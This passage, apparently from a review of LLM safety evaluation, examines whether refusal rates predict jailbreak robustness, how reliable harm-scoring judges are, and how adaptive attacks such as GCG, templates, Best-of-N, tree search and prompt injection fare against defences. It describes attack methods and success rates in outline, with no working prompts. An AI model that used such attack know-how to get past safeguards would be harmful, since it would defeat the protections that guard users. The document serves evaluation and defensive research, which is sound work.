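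Ma and colleagues merged three base models with two kinds of specialist, one good at mathematics and one "uncensored", with its tendency to refuse removed. Varying the merging method and fractions gave 120 merged models, and the team sent each one 400 direct requests. They then attacked a selection of the models with GCG, an automated search that uses a model's internals to find text that weakens its refusals, running it for 100 steps on each of 50 randomly chosen requests. As in Beyer and colleagues' study, the same two classifiers both had to flag an answer. This rule matched the team's hand labels on 84 of 100 answers.

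Their central comparison is between Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Before any merging, Qwen failed on 19.5% of the 400 direct requests and Llama on 17.0%, a difference that could be due to chance. GCG succeeded on 48% of the 50 requests against Qwen and 22% against Llama. With a medium-strength mathematics merge, the direct failure rate fell to 10% for Qwen and 8% for Llama, and GCG's success rate fell to 28% and 12%, respectively. When the team gave GCG 500 steps, its success rate rose to 40% on the Qwen merge and stayed at 12% on the Llama merge.

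With a sample of only fifty requests, the gap between 28% and 12% is only about two standard errors, though the gap at 500 steps is more than three. Two other attacks did better against Qwen's mathematics merges than against Llama's. One tried six fixed jailbreak templates on each request and succeeded on 66–76% of requests against Qwen and 22–24% against Llama. The other used a small language model as the attacker and succeeded on 16% against Qwen and 8% against Llama.

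A buyer who saw only the direct failure rates would have wrongly thought these two models were about equally safe. The direct test still ranked them correctly, with Qwen slightly worse both before and after the merge.

The same is true of the rest of the GCG results. Ma and colleagues publish direct failure rates and GCG success rates for 21 models, made up of three base models and six merges of each. The rank correlation between the two rates is about 0.90, close to what Beyer and colleagues found. This is partly because the uncensored merges and the third base, Mistral-7B, which had weak safety training, do badly on both tests. But the correlation is still about 0.85 among the eight remaining models, which are Qwen and Llama with and without the mathematics merge. Neither figure is precise, because the 21 models come from only three bases. Still, the correlations show that Ma and colleagues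 overstate their GCG results when they write that "static safety does not predict adaptive robustness". Models with lower direct failure rates tended to have lower GCG success rates, although a low direct failure rate did not guarantee a low GCG success rate.

The template attack gives better evidence against using direct requests to predict resistance to attack. Ma and colleagues ran it on three more base models, each with a medium-strength mathematics merge.

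| Base of the merged model | Direct failure rate | Template attack | GCG, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 2% | 60% | 4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8% | 22–24% | 12% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 10% | 70% | 28% |
| Phi-4-mini | 14% | 14% | 32% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 14% | 70% | 10% |

Gemma had the lowest direct failure rate of the six bases, at 2%, but the templates succeeded against it on 60% of the requests. With 50 requests, the 95% interval for that 60% is about 46% to 72%, so the weakness is real. The merge didn't cause it, since the original Gemma failed on 64%. Phi-4-mini failed seven times as often as Gemma on direct requests, but the templates didn't raise its failure rate.

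Across these five models, the rank correlation between direct failures and template failures is close to zero. With so few models, the 95% interval runs from about −0.88 to 0.88, so the true correlation could still be high. The results do show that an individual model's failures on direct requests can be a very poor guide to its failures on templates.

The template attack is static, although Ma and colleagues call their subject adaptive robustness. It sends the same six prompts to every model and keeps the answer that looks least like a refusal. GCG does adapt to the model, but it found almost nothing wrong with Gemma in 100 steps. Ma and colleagues decline to rank the model families by GCG because a fixed number of steps works much better on some families than on others. Anyone using GCG alone as the reference test would have concluded that the direct test was right about Gemma.

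The team also disclosed that it departed from its plan. It had planned to make a general gap between direct and attacked failure rates its headline only if the gap averaged more than 15 points and the confidence interval excluded 10. The gap averaged 20 points for Qwen and its mathematics merges, 3 points for the corresponding Llama models and about 1 point for the Mistral models. The team therefore reported that the two measures diverge, a claim it chose after seeing the data. Another team should test that claim on new models before anyone relies on it. The models were also small, at most 14 billion parameters, and a stronger attacker could have raised any of the success rates.

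### Judging a modification

A developer modifying a model wants to know whether fewer failures on direct requests mean more resistance to attack. Beyer and colleagues tested this on checkpoints of Llama-3-8B-Instruct after between 1 and 300 steps of circuit-breaker training, which teaches a model to disrupt its own internal processing when it starts on a harmful answer. The ASR of the full attack generally rose and fell with all three proxies, and Beyer and colleagues report the highest rank correlation for direct requests.

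That is encouraging for a developer deciding when to stop this kind of training. It is weak evidence about other changes, since it concerns one method applied to one model. If longer training steadily lowers both failure rates, a developer could rank the checkpoints just as well by their number of training steps, without testing them.

The merges are a more varied set of modifications. In the GCG results from Ma and colleagues, 16 of 18 merges moved the direct failure rate and the GCG success rate in the same direction relative to the unmerged base. The true agreement may be lower, because all six merges of a base are compared with the same measurement of that base, and an error in it shifts all six comparisons together. The sizes of the changes matched less well. The strongest uncensored merge raised Qwen's direct failure rate by 42 points on the 50 requests but its GCG success rate by only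 10.

Ma and colleagues also tried to repair merges that had made a model less safe. Their method removes the part of the weight change that lies in the directions they associate with refusal.

| Merged model | Direct failure rate, before and after repair | GCG success, before and after repair |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | 31% → 18% | 34% → 16% |
| Qwen | 46% → 18% | 54% → 36% |
| Qwen, with a different uncensored model | 62% → 42% | 50% → 54% |
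| Mistral | 59% → 48% | 68% → 66% |

All four repairs worked when judged by direct requests, but GCG success fell noticeably after only two. Both drops were 18 points, only about two standard errors with 50 requests. With the first Qwen repair, the template attack's success rate went from 72% to 76%. A developer who approved this repair based on refusals alone would have restored the model's refusals without making it harder to jailbreak with templates. Intervention-level validation is meant to catch this failure, which occurred even though the study's rank correlation across models was about 0.90.

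### Newer and larger models

The evidence on larger models comes mostly from static attacks. In the jailbreak benchmark by Maple and colleagues, eleven static attacks on eight open-weight models raised the share of unsafe answers from 11.08% to 18.65%. The increase, which the benchmark reports as a resilience gap, averaged 7.57 percentage points.

The gap varied widely around that average. The three smaller models had a mean gap of about 21 points, which implies that the five larger ones averaged roughly zero. Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6 did better under attack. Gaps that differ this much can easily change how the models rank, whereas a gap of 7.57 points in every model would have left their order unchanged.

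The benchmark's table pools the eight models and gives rates only by type of harm, so it allows comparison across harms but not across models. The rank correlation between plain and attacked rates over the eleven types is about 0.48, with a 95% interval from roughly −0.17 to 0.84. Violent crime had the lowest plain rate, 1.56%, which rose to 16.67% under attack. Sexual content had the highest, 20.31%, which fell to 17.67%. Plain rates varied thirteenfold across the types, while attacked rates all lay between 14.78% and 22.66%. A developer who used the plain rates to decide which harms needed no further work would have neglected violent crime.

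The way Maple and colleagues chose the benchmark's requests limits these comparisons. They kept only requests that drew unsafe answers from at least two of twelve models in a screening round, then favoured those that most models had handled safely. The plain failure rate therefore applies to an unusual set of requests rather than a random sample.

The judge is the larger problem. On a set of answers that people had labelled, it passed 16.4% of the unsafe ones and flagged 37.9% of the safe ones. With those error rates, it would flag at least 37.9% of all answers on the full benchmark, but the reported figure is 18.65%. The labelled answers were presumably harder to grade than most, so the judge's accuracy on the full benchmark is unknown. If it makes more mistakes on answers to disguised requests than on plain refusals, some of the resilience gap comes from those mistakes.

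Results were more uniform in an earlier edition of the benchmark, MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*. None of the 39 unnamed systems did better under attack than without it, and 35 received a lower safety grade, 29 of them by exactly one level on a five-level scale. Such a nearly uniform drop would preserve much of the ranking. The two editions used different models, requests, attacks and judges, so the difference in results doesn't show that models have changed.

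The gap can be far larger when the disguise is unfamiliar. In *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark*, Galisai, Cifani and colleagues (2026) rewrote harmful requests in literary and scholarly styles and sent them to 31 recent models, with one attempt per rewrite. Plain requests drew unsafe answers 3.84% of the time and the rewrites about 55% of the time. Anthropic's models gave unsafe answers to 16.7% of the rewrites, 14 points more than for plain requests, and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 did so for 74.1%, 72.5 points more. By subtraction, the failure rates on plain requests were about 3% for Anthropic and 2% for Moonshot. Moonshot's model therefore did slightly better on plain requests but failed more than four times as often on the rewrites. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) also treats refusal rate and robustness as different quantities.

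Refusal tests are better at predicting how models respond to new harmful requests. *SSP-Bench* (Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil, 2026) generated harmful prompts from records of real AI incidents and compared 24 models' results on them with their scores on nine existing safety tests. The average of the nine tests had a Kendall correlation of −0.016 with the new results. Two of the nine measured harmful language in the output instead of refusal, and their scores ran in the opposite direction. Without those two, the correlation rose to 0.670, which means that the old and new refusal tests ranked about five in six pairs of models in the same order. The new prompts were not an adaptive attack, so this result supports using a refusal score only to predict other refusals, and only if it isn't averaged with scores for harmful language.

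## How reliable are the classifiers that score harmful answers?

Safety testing uses classifiers as judges in two ways. A developer may run a judge over a model's answers and report the average score as a cheap proxy for safety. Researchers also use a judge to decide which attack attempts succeeded, so the judge affects the attack success rate (ASR) in the reference test. Its mistakes are harder to notice there because researchers treat the ASR as the truth when they check a proxy against it.

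### Kinds of judge

| Judge | What it checks | A mistake it could make about the card trick |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal keywords | Whether the answer contains a stock refusal phrase | Counts "What a fun question!" as a success |
| Toxicity classifier | Whether the language is hateful, insulting or threatening | Passes a polite and accurate explanation |
| Harmfulness classifier | Whether the answer does the harmful thing requested | Flags a confident explanation that is wrong |
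| Language model with a rubric | Written questions, such as how specific the answer is | Gives high marks for explaining a different trick |
| Panel | Whether several judges agree | Flags a wrong explanation that misleads all its members |
| People | Whether the answer breaks a written rule | Can't tell whether the method works, unless they are magicians |

A judge's false-positive rate is the share of harmless answers it flags, and its miss rate is the share of harmful answers it passes.

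### Refusal keywords

Many early jailbreak papers relied on keyword judges, which cost almost nothing to run. These judges count an attack as successful if the answer contains no phrase from a list of common refusals.

Nguyen and colleagues ran eight attacks on three small open-weight models, using 50 harmful requests per model. One attack translated the requests into languages that are rare in training data. A keyword judge scored 144 of the 150 answers to this attack as successes (96.0%), while a language model applying a rubric scored four as successes (2.7%). The attack ranked first of the eight by keywords and last by the rubric. The team then read 50 answers from one model, one per request, and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. Nobody had checked the rubric judge against human labels in this setting, so the 2.7% may also be wrong, but the keyword figure is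 clearly much too high.

Other comparisons with human labels support the same conclusion. In *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026), a keyword judge flagged 53.2% of harmless answers, while GPT-4 flagged 4.8%. *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) found that a keyword judge agreed with people on only 56.0% of 300 examples.

Keywords work better when most of the harmless answers are ordinary refusals. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) compared eight judges on 1,040 answers from two Llama models attacked with GCG, an automated search for text that weakens refusals. People labelled 48 of the answers harmful. The keyword judge missed seven of these and wrongly flagged 27 of the other 992, a false-positive rate of under 3%.

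### Why toxicity is the wrong quantity

Toxicity scores suit a website that wants to remove abusive comments, but they don't measure whether an answer gives dangerous help. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, notes that an answer can contain toxic language without fulfilling a harmful request, or fulfil it in neutral language.

Some jailbreak studies have used toxicity scores. *From LLMs to MLLMs to Agents* (2025), a survey, reports that a score above 0.7 on Perspective API, a popular toxicity classifier, counts as clearly harmful and one below 0.3 as generally benign. It also reports that longer texts tend to get lower scores, which is a serious flaw for judging jailbreaks because detailed instructions tend to be long.

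The most direct evidence concerns OpenAI's moderation classifier, which covers several kinds of harmful content besides toxicity. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, it missed 35 of the 48 harmful answers and flagged 45 harmless ones. Its attack success rate of 5.6% per answer (58 successes) was close to the 4.6% from human labels only because these errors nearly cancelled out.

The classifier also did badly at ranking attacks. In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) collected human ratings of 1,361 answers to 17 kinds of jailbreak. For attacks on GPT-3.5 Turbo, the moderation classifier's ranking had a rank correlation of −0.10 with the human ranking. With only 17 attacks, the 95% interval runs from about −0.56 to 0.40, so the true correlation could be weakly positive.

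A buyer would need to know whether toxicity scores correlate with attack success rate (ASR) across models, but no published study appears to have tested this. The comparison by Deniz and colleagues came closest, but it did not include an adaptive attack.

### Rubrics

Souly and colleagues proposed a rubric, StrongREJECT, that asks how much an answer would help the attacker. A language model decides whether the answer is a refusal, then rates how specific and how convincing it is. With both ratings rescaled to run from 0 to 1,

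score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing)/2,

where "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. A model that cheerfully agrees to explain the card trick and then rambles has not refused, but it scores close to 0.

On average, keyword scores were 0.48 higher than the human ratings, and rubric scores were 0.01 higher. The rank correlation with the human ranking of attacks was −0.39 for keywords, 0.85 for the rubric and 0.82 for HarmBench's classifier, a language model trained to recognise specified harmful behaviours.

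Souly and colleagues also found that the attacks that were best at preventing refusals tended to make the answers worse, which is one reason keywords are misleading. They showed this on Dolphin, a model with its safety training removed. There were no refusals to overcome, so an attack could only change the quality of the answers. The same attacks also lowered GPT-4o's scores on harmless exam questions.

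Recent results for rubrics are also good. Mu compared six judges on two sets of human-labelled answers. The best, JADES, splits a harmful request into smaller questions and scores the answer to each. It agreed with the human labels on 92.3% of 400 answers in the first set and 95.2% of 330 in the second. StrongREJECT came second on both. The team behind JADES also built the first set, but JADES did just as well on the second, which another team built.

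High agreement with people can still overstate how well a judge identifies harmful answers. The second set contained 73 successful jailbreaks, so a judge that labeled every answer harmless would have agreed with people 78% of the time. One simpler judge reached 85.5% agreement, but more than a third of the answers it flagged were harmless.

In *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems*, Biskupski and Kleber (2026) tested 37 language models as judges on 534 items and found that GPT-4o and several large open models agreed closely with human labels. But only 34 of the items were jailbreaks, and one person labelled all 534.

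### The audit of flagged answers

Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, found the classifiers much less reliable. They tested four open-weight models on 100 requests, using four attacks and repeated direct requests, and scored all the answers with a version of StrongREJECT. People labelled 6,642 of the answers it flagged as harmful, and only 1,437 (22%) were. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, four other judges did little better than guessing on average.

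This doesn't contradict the good results above, because the answers were different. Schwinn and colleagues labelled only answers that one judge had already flagged, which left out most of the plain refusals that any judge would get right. The number of harmless answers also matters. One of the attacks, Best-of-N, makes up to 10,000 slightly altered attempts at each request, and most of them fail. Suppose 3 answers in 1,000 are harmful and a judge flags 90% of those and 1% of the rest. The judge is wrong about only 1% of all answers, but the share of its flags that are correct, called its precision, is

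0.0027/(0.0027 + 0.00997) = 21%.

Judges therefore do better than a "coin flip" on a typical set of answers. The phrase is still a fair warning about ASR, though, because ASR counts the answers that judges flag. On one small model, Best-of-N had the highest ASR of the attacks tested, but the lowest once Schwinn and colleagues multiplied each ASR by the judge's precision. They also found that human ratings of harmfulness did not consistently rise as the attacks continued optimising.

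### Do panels or newer judges help?

Combining judges helps only if they make different mistakes. Schwinn and colleagues measured how accurate each of their four judges was on answers that the other three had got wrong. For three of the judges, accuracy fell from 51–59% overall to 17–30% on those answers. It would have stayed about the same if the errors had been independent. A panel such as the five judges in *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* can therefore agree on a wrong verdict.

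Panels of judges can also miss many harmful answers. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) checked a three-judge system against human labels on 600 answers. The system flagged only 2.3% of the harmless answers, but it missed 23.6% of the successful jailbreaks. It missed 33% in biology and 11.4% in cybersecurity, so a model equally weak in both would appear safer in biology.

Newer language models aren't always better judges. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that GPT-4o-mini agreed with people on 93% of 200 answers and the newer Claude Sonnet 5 on 82%. The paper describes the harm rates it measured with GPT-4o-mini as mild underestimates, since 13 of the judge's 14 errors were missed harm. They may not be so mild. The sample consisted of 100 answers that the judge had flagged and 100 that it had passed, so 13% of the passed answers were harmful. If that share holds generally,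 a model with 10% of its answers flagged would have a true harm rate of

0.10 × 0.99 + 0.90 × 0.13 = 21.6%.

*Jev-as-a-Reward* (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 on 200 human-labelled answers. Among the answers that the study's own judge was unsure about, GPT-5.6 Sol caught eight of the nine harmful ones, with fewer than half as many false positives as GPT-4o-mini. The study's judge had confidently rated ten other harmful answers as harmless, and GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 each caught only one of those. Ten is a small sample, and some of the misses may be matters of opinion, because the two people who labelled the answers disagreed on 29 of the 200.

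### How a judge can reverse a ranking

Schultzberg's example showed how uneven judge errors can hide an improvement, and they can also put two models in the wrong order. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, express the average ASR that a judge reports in terms of the true ASR, *α*:

reported ASR = sensitivity × *α* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *α*).

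Sensitivity is the share of harmful answers that the judge flags, and specificity is the share of harmless answers that it passes. Suppose an attack's true success rate is 5% against model A and 8% against model B. The judge's sensitivity is 0.90 for both models, but its specificity is 0.95 for A and 0.99 for B, perhaps because A refuses in an unusual style.

- Model A: 0.90 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.95 = 9.25%
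- Model B: 0.90 × 0.08 + 0.01 × 0.92 = 8.12%

Model A now looks weaker than model B, although it is safer. A researcher who knows the judge's error rates can undo the mistake by solving the equation for *α*:

*α* = (reported ASR + specificity − 1)/(sensitivity + specificity − 1).

For model A, this gives (0.0925 − 0.05)/0.85 = 5%. Schwinn and colleagues instead multiply the reported ASR by precision, which gives 4.5% for A and 7.2% for B. Their method restores the correct order of the two models and requires people to label only flagged answers, but it leaves out the harmful answers that the judge missed.

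Either correction needs many labels. If the specificity of 0.95 came from 100 harmless answers, with five wrongly flagged, the 95% interval for the false-positive rate would run from about 2% to 11%. Model A's true ASR could then be anywhere from zero to about 8%. With 1,000 harmless answers, the ASR range would narrow to 3.3% to 6.3%, before counting any other source of error.

A judge can be equally accurate on two models and still misstate the difference between their attack success rates (ASRs). In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, a judge is 80% accurate on each of two systems, both with a true ASR of 50%. The measured ASRs are 60% and 46% because the judge makes more false positives on the first system and misses more harmful answers on the second.

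Real judges vary by much more than this. Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) report in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* that the HarmBench classifier's false-positive rate on text answers was 1–6% for most models, but 38% for Cygnet, a specially defended model, and 43% for a model with circuit-breaker training. Beyer and colleagues tracked ASR across checkpoints trained with circuit breakers, so their judges could have caused part of the change they saw. In *MultiBreak* (2026), the ASRs from two newer judges differed by about 30% for DeepSeek-7B and by a similar amount for Qwen3-8B.

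### Attempts and success rules

Two ASRs aren't comparable if the attackers had different numbers of attempts, even with a perfect judge. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a paper that reported an ASR of 89% for a new attack and 31% for GCG. For each request, the judge scored the most promising of 392 answers from the new attack, but only a single answer from GCG. If each answer had a 1% chance of being harmful, 392 answers would include at least one harmful one 98% of the time.

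Repeating a plain request many times can work about as well as an elaborate jailbreak. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 unmodified requests to Llama 2 7B, 50 times each, and at least one attempt succeeded for 83% of the requests. In an earlier study of the same model, the best of 17 jailbreaks reached 88% with about the same number of attempts, though with a different judge. Some of the 160 requests were barely harmful. Of the ten about political activities, only one clearly asked for something that OpenAI's policy forbade.

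Budgets can also reverse a ranking of attacks. On one model, Nguyen and colleagues measured an ASR per request of 64% for an attack that rewrites requests and 32% for one that uses fictional scenarios. When they limited both attacks to five answers per request, the rewriting attack fell to 16% and the fictional one rose to 66%. The rewriting attack also went from five starting points to one, so the number of answers may not explain the whole change.

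The more attempts a test makes, the more likely a classifier is to wrongly flag at least one harmless answer. The reference test of Beyer and colleagues made 727 attempts per request and needed only one success. If the classifiers wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless answers, independently each time, a request that produced 727 harmless answers would still have a 52% chance (1 − 0.999⁷²⁷) of being counted as a success. Requiring two classifiers to agree lowers that risk. The ranking of the models could also stay the same despite such errors, if they affected all the models about equally.

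Nguyen and colleagues found a similar pattern when they repeated undisguised requests to Llama 2. With one answer per request, the ASR was zero by both the keyword judge and the rubric judge. With 100 answers per request, it was 100% by the keyword judge and 50% by the rubric judge, while the team estimated about 42% from an informal reading. Repetition therefore seems to have exposed a real weakness, which the keyword judge overstated.

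Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) studied how randomness in the judge's verdicts affects ASR. They tested four attacks on five models and counted a success only if a judge returned ten verdicts of "harmful" in a row. This lowered the ASR by 12 to 24 points compared with a single verdict. The effect came from the judge's temperature, which controls how random its output is. At a temperature of 0, the verdicts never changed, so requiring more of them didn't affect the ASR. Raising the temperature to 1 lowered the ASR by up to 54 points. The attacks still ranked in the same order, though some comparisons used only ten requests.

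Requiring ten matching verdicts also discards real successes. A judge that recognises a harmful answer 95% of the time, independently on each try, would do so ten times in a row only about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). Setting the temperature to 0 avoids random variation without this loss, but it doesn't correct the judge's consistent mistakes.

### Errors in the software

Programming errors can change the ASR as well. *AdversariaLLM* (2025) describes tools for running attacks, which its developers built after finding faults in existing ones. Models read text as tokens, which are short pieces of words, and GCG builds its attacks from them. Some sequences of tokens can't come from any text a user could type, and older software let some of these through. The developers found such sequences in 94% of 3,000 GCG runs. Fixing this and related faults raised the ASR by up to 28% on some models, so the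 older software had made those models look safer than they were.

Processing several requests at once also changed the answers. For Llama 3.1 8B, the standard software gave the same answer as when it processed the request alone only 19% of the time, compared with 71% for the new tools. A companion package provides 13 published judges and warns users who change the original settings.

### Making a reference test usable

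High overall agreement with people is not enough to validate a judge, because the errors may be concentrated in one condition. The judge in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) agreed with human raters on 94.8% of 97 answers. In one control condition, though, its labels gave an attack success rate of 32.3%, while the raters found one success in 17 answers (5.9%).

*Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?* (2026) used a less accurate judge but checked it in a more useful way. One person labelled 250 answers across four experimental conditions, with extra answers near the judge's cut-off. The judge matched only 80% of these labels, but using the human labels instead would have changed the attack success rates by −3.4 to +7.2 points without reversing any main comparison, so the judge was accurate enough for that study's conclusions.

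The people who label the answers need a written rule. When nine reviewers labelled a sample for Maple and colleagues, their reliability was 0.88 on whether an answer was unsafe, but only 0.54 and 0.63 on the two judgements on which that verdict was based. Definitions of a harmful answer also differ between studies. Schwinn and colleagues counted a willing answer as harmful even if its instructions would fail, whereas StrongREJECT gives credit for useful information. The cut-off also affects the attack success rate. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, one judge's ratings from 1 to 5 gave a rate of 4.6% when 3 or higher counted as success and 1.3% when only a 5 did.

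Attacks should have equal budgets, but the number of attempts doesn't fully measure a budget. *AdversariaLLM* records queries, time and computation, and separates the resources used to find an attack from those used to sample answers with it. GCG uses most of its budget for the search and Best-of-N uses most of its budget for sampling, so limiting only the search or only the sampling would favour one of the attacks.

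Human labels are affordable for a study of this size, at least for answers that don't require an expert. Souly and colleagues spent $2,500 on labels for 1,361 answers, most of them labelled by several people. At that rate, a study of ten models and six attacks could label 100 answers for each combination, some flagged and some passed, for about $11,000, or 6,000 answers in total. For two models as close as A and B, 100 answers per combination would still be too few.

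## Do fixed jailbreak benchmarks predict adaptive attacks?

A fixed jailbreak benchmark is a harder test than a list of direct requests, because every request comes with an attempt to get around the model's refusals. Its score might indicate the level of risk, such as whether an adaptive attacker would succeed on 2% or 40% of requests, or only how several models or defences would rank against such an attacker.

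### The precedent in image classification

This problem first appeared in research on image classifiers. An attacker can make a classifier name the wrong object by changing a photograph's pixels too slightly for a person to notice. Many teams published defences that did well against fixed attacks. In 2018, Athalye and colleagues adapted the attacks to the defences, and many of the defences failed. In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen more, whose designers had already tested them with adaptive attacks (both results are summarised in *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026). An adaptive test by a weak attacker can therefore mislead people just as a fixed test can.

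In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues re-tested 12 published defences for language models. Most of the defences had reported attack success rates (ASRs) near zero, but the re-tests reached ASRs above 90% against most of them, according to *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026).

### Three Anthropic models

The largest comparison on recent commercial models is *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026), the study with the five-judge panel mentioned earlier. Franco used uncensored open-weight models to attack Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 through an API, with 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories. One language model scored the answers during each attack and flagged apparent successes. Five judges from different companies then graded the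 flagged answers, and an answer counted as a success if at least four judges agreed. The panel never saw the answers that the first model hadn't flagged, so the true success rates may be higher.

| Attack family | Uses the target's replies? | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed obfuscation | No | 0.17% | 0.04% | Not run |
| One-shot persuasion | No | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
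| Iterative refinement (partial run) | Yes | 7.66% | 4.70% | Not run |
| Tree search | Yes | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |

The ASRs for obfuscation and tree search are not directly comparable, because Franco made six obfuscated attempts per request and reports the ASR per attempt, whereas the tree-search ASR is per request. Comparing them directly makes tree search appear fifty times as successful against Opus 4.8. Obfuscation succeeded in 80 of 46,956 attempts against that model. If every success fell on a different request, the ASR per request would be 80/7,826, or 1.0%, and tree search would be about eight times as successful. For Fable 5, the same calculation gives at most 0.2% for obfuscation, so tree search was at least 23 times as successful.

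Franco groups persuasion with the adaptive attacks, but it is static because the attacking model rewrites the request once and never receives a reply from the target. Persuasion succeeded a twelfth as often as tree search against Fable 5, about a third as often against Opus 4.8 and nearly nine-tenths as often against Fable 5.1. A developer who tested only obfuscation would have concluded that static attacks no longer work on these models. About half of the tree-search successes against the two Fable models came at the first step, when the attacker normally hasn't received a reply. Some of tree search's advantage may therefore come from making several attempts rather than from adapting.

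The models' ranking varied less across attacks than their scores did. Fable 5 was safer than Opus 4.8 under obfuscation, persuasion and tree search. Fable 5.1 was the least safe of the three models under persuasion, but under tree search its score was too close to Opus 4.8's to separate them (8.75% and 8.52%). Three models are too few for a useful correlation.

Obfuscation results were a poorer guide to which harms needed work. Across the ten categories for Opus 4.8, the success rates of obfuscation and tree search had a rank correlation of about 0.35 (95% interval −0.36 to 0.80). Criminal and economic requests had one of the lowest obfuscation success rates, with three successes in about 6,100 attempts, but the second-highest tree-search success rate, 11.5%.

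#### Models that don't answer

Much of the difference between the models comes from how often they answered at all. Over tree search and persuasion combined, Opus 4.8 gave a non-empty response to 91.0% of attempts, Fable 5 to 56.1% and Fable 5.1 to 76.4%. An empty response can't be harmful, so

ASR = share answered × ASR among answered attempts.

Under tree search, the ASR among answered attempts was 10.13% for Opus 4.8, 9.74% for Fable 5 and 12.07% for Fable 5.1. Dividing each overall ASR by these figures shows that the models answered about 84%, 52% and 73% of attempts, respectively. Counting only answered attempts shrinks the gap between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 from 3.5 points to 0.4, so nearly all of Fable 5's advantage over Opus 4.8 under tree search came from answering less often. Under persuasion, the ASR among answered attempts was 3.07%, 0.69% and 9.50%, so Fable 5 also resisted better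 when it did answer.

The overall ASR is still the right figure for estimating misuse, because an attacker gains nothing from an empty response. But a model that often returns empty responses may also do so for harmless requests, which Franco did not test. The rates among answered attempts are hard to compare across models because the three models answered different sets of requests. If Fable 5 left the most harmful requests unanswered, the ones it answered may have been easier or harder to exploit than those Opus 4.8 answered.

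#### The change of attacker

Franco attacked Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Some months later, he attacked Fable 5.1 with a newer 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.8 model and changed the scorer that steered the tree search. The newer attacker may have written more persuasive requests. Franco argues that a stronger attacker should have done better everywhere, yet tree search's success rate on child-safety requests fell from 10.2% for Fable 5 to 5.5% for Fable 5.1. This is only weak reassurance, because an attacker that writes better could improve persuasion more than it improves tree search. Attacking Fable 5 again with the newer model would settle the question, but Franco has not done so. In Anthropic's own tests on direct requests, Fable 5.1 was also slightly worse than Fable 5.

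The voting rule also changes which model ranks weakest in one comparison. With tree search and persuasion pooled, Fable 5.1 was the weakest at 8.19%, followed by Opus 4.8 at 5.76% and Fable 5 at 2.72%. If two votes out of five had been enough, Opus 4.8 would have been the weakest at 9.91%, followed by Fable 5.1 at 9.75%. Fable 5 was the safest under every rule.

### Defences against prompt injection

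Software can often check whether a model carried out an injected instruction, such as sending money to the wrong account, so prompt injection tests depend less on judges.

*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang et al., 2026) tested seven published defences on two small models, using five fixed attacks and six adaptive ones. On Qwen3-4B, the most successful fixed attack against each defence had an average success rate of 21.7%, compared with 41.8% for the most successful adaptive attack. On Llama-3.1-8B, the averages were 12.4% and 23.9%.

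| Defence | How it works | Qwen3-4B, fixed → adaptive | Llama-3.1-8B, fixed → adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 46.2% → 57.5% | 30.5% → 35.0% |
| Spotlighting | Marks untrusted text | 45.7% → 52.5% | 19.3% → 20.0% |
| Sandwiching | Puts reminders around untrusted text | 25.5% → 27.5% | 10.0% → 10.0% |
| PromptGuard | Classifier that filters text | 31.2% → 57.5% | 15.7% → 25.0% |
| PIGuard | Classifier that filters text | 5.7% → 50.0% | 3.1% → 35.0% |
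| DataSentinel | Hidden test instruction | 33.6% → 50.0% | 23.1% → 25.0% |
| MELON | Comparison with a second run | 6.0% → 30.0% | 6.4% → 32.5% |
| MetaSecAlign | Further training | 4.5% → 25.0% | 9.3% → 20.0% |

The average rise is hard to interpret because the fixed and adaptive attacks were tested on different cases. The fixed attacks ran on 420 cases. The adaptive attacks took far more resources, so He and colleagues ran them on only 40 cases, all chosen because at least one fixed attack had succeeded on them when the model had no defence. On Qwen3-4B without a defence, the best fixed attack succeeded on 46.2% of all cases. If about that share of cases is vulnerable, and a defence fails only on vulnerable cases, testing only those cases would roughly double its ASR. That alone could account for more than the whole average rise from 21.7% to 41.8%.

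It could not plausibly explain the result for PIGuard, because it would raise the ASR from 5.7% to only about 12%, and the measured ASR was 50%. With only 40 cases, the 95% interval for that 50% runs from about 35% to 65%, which is still well above 12%. Adapting the attack clearly helped against PIGuard, but we can't tell from He and colleagues' averages how much it helps in general.

The adaptive attacks were not especially strong either. On Qwen3-4B without a defence, the best of them succeeded on 57.5% of the 40 cases, though at least one fixed attack had succeeded on each.

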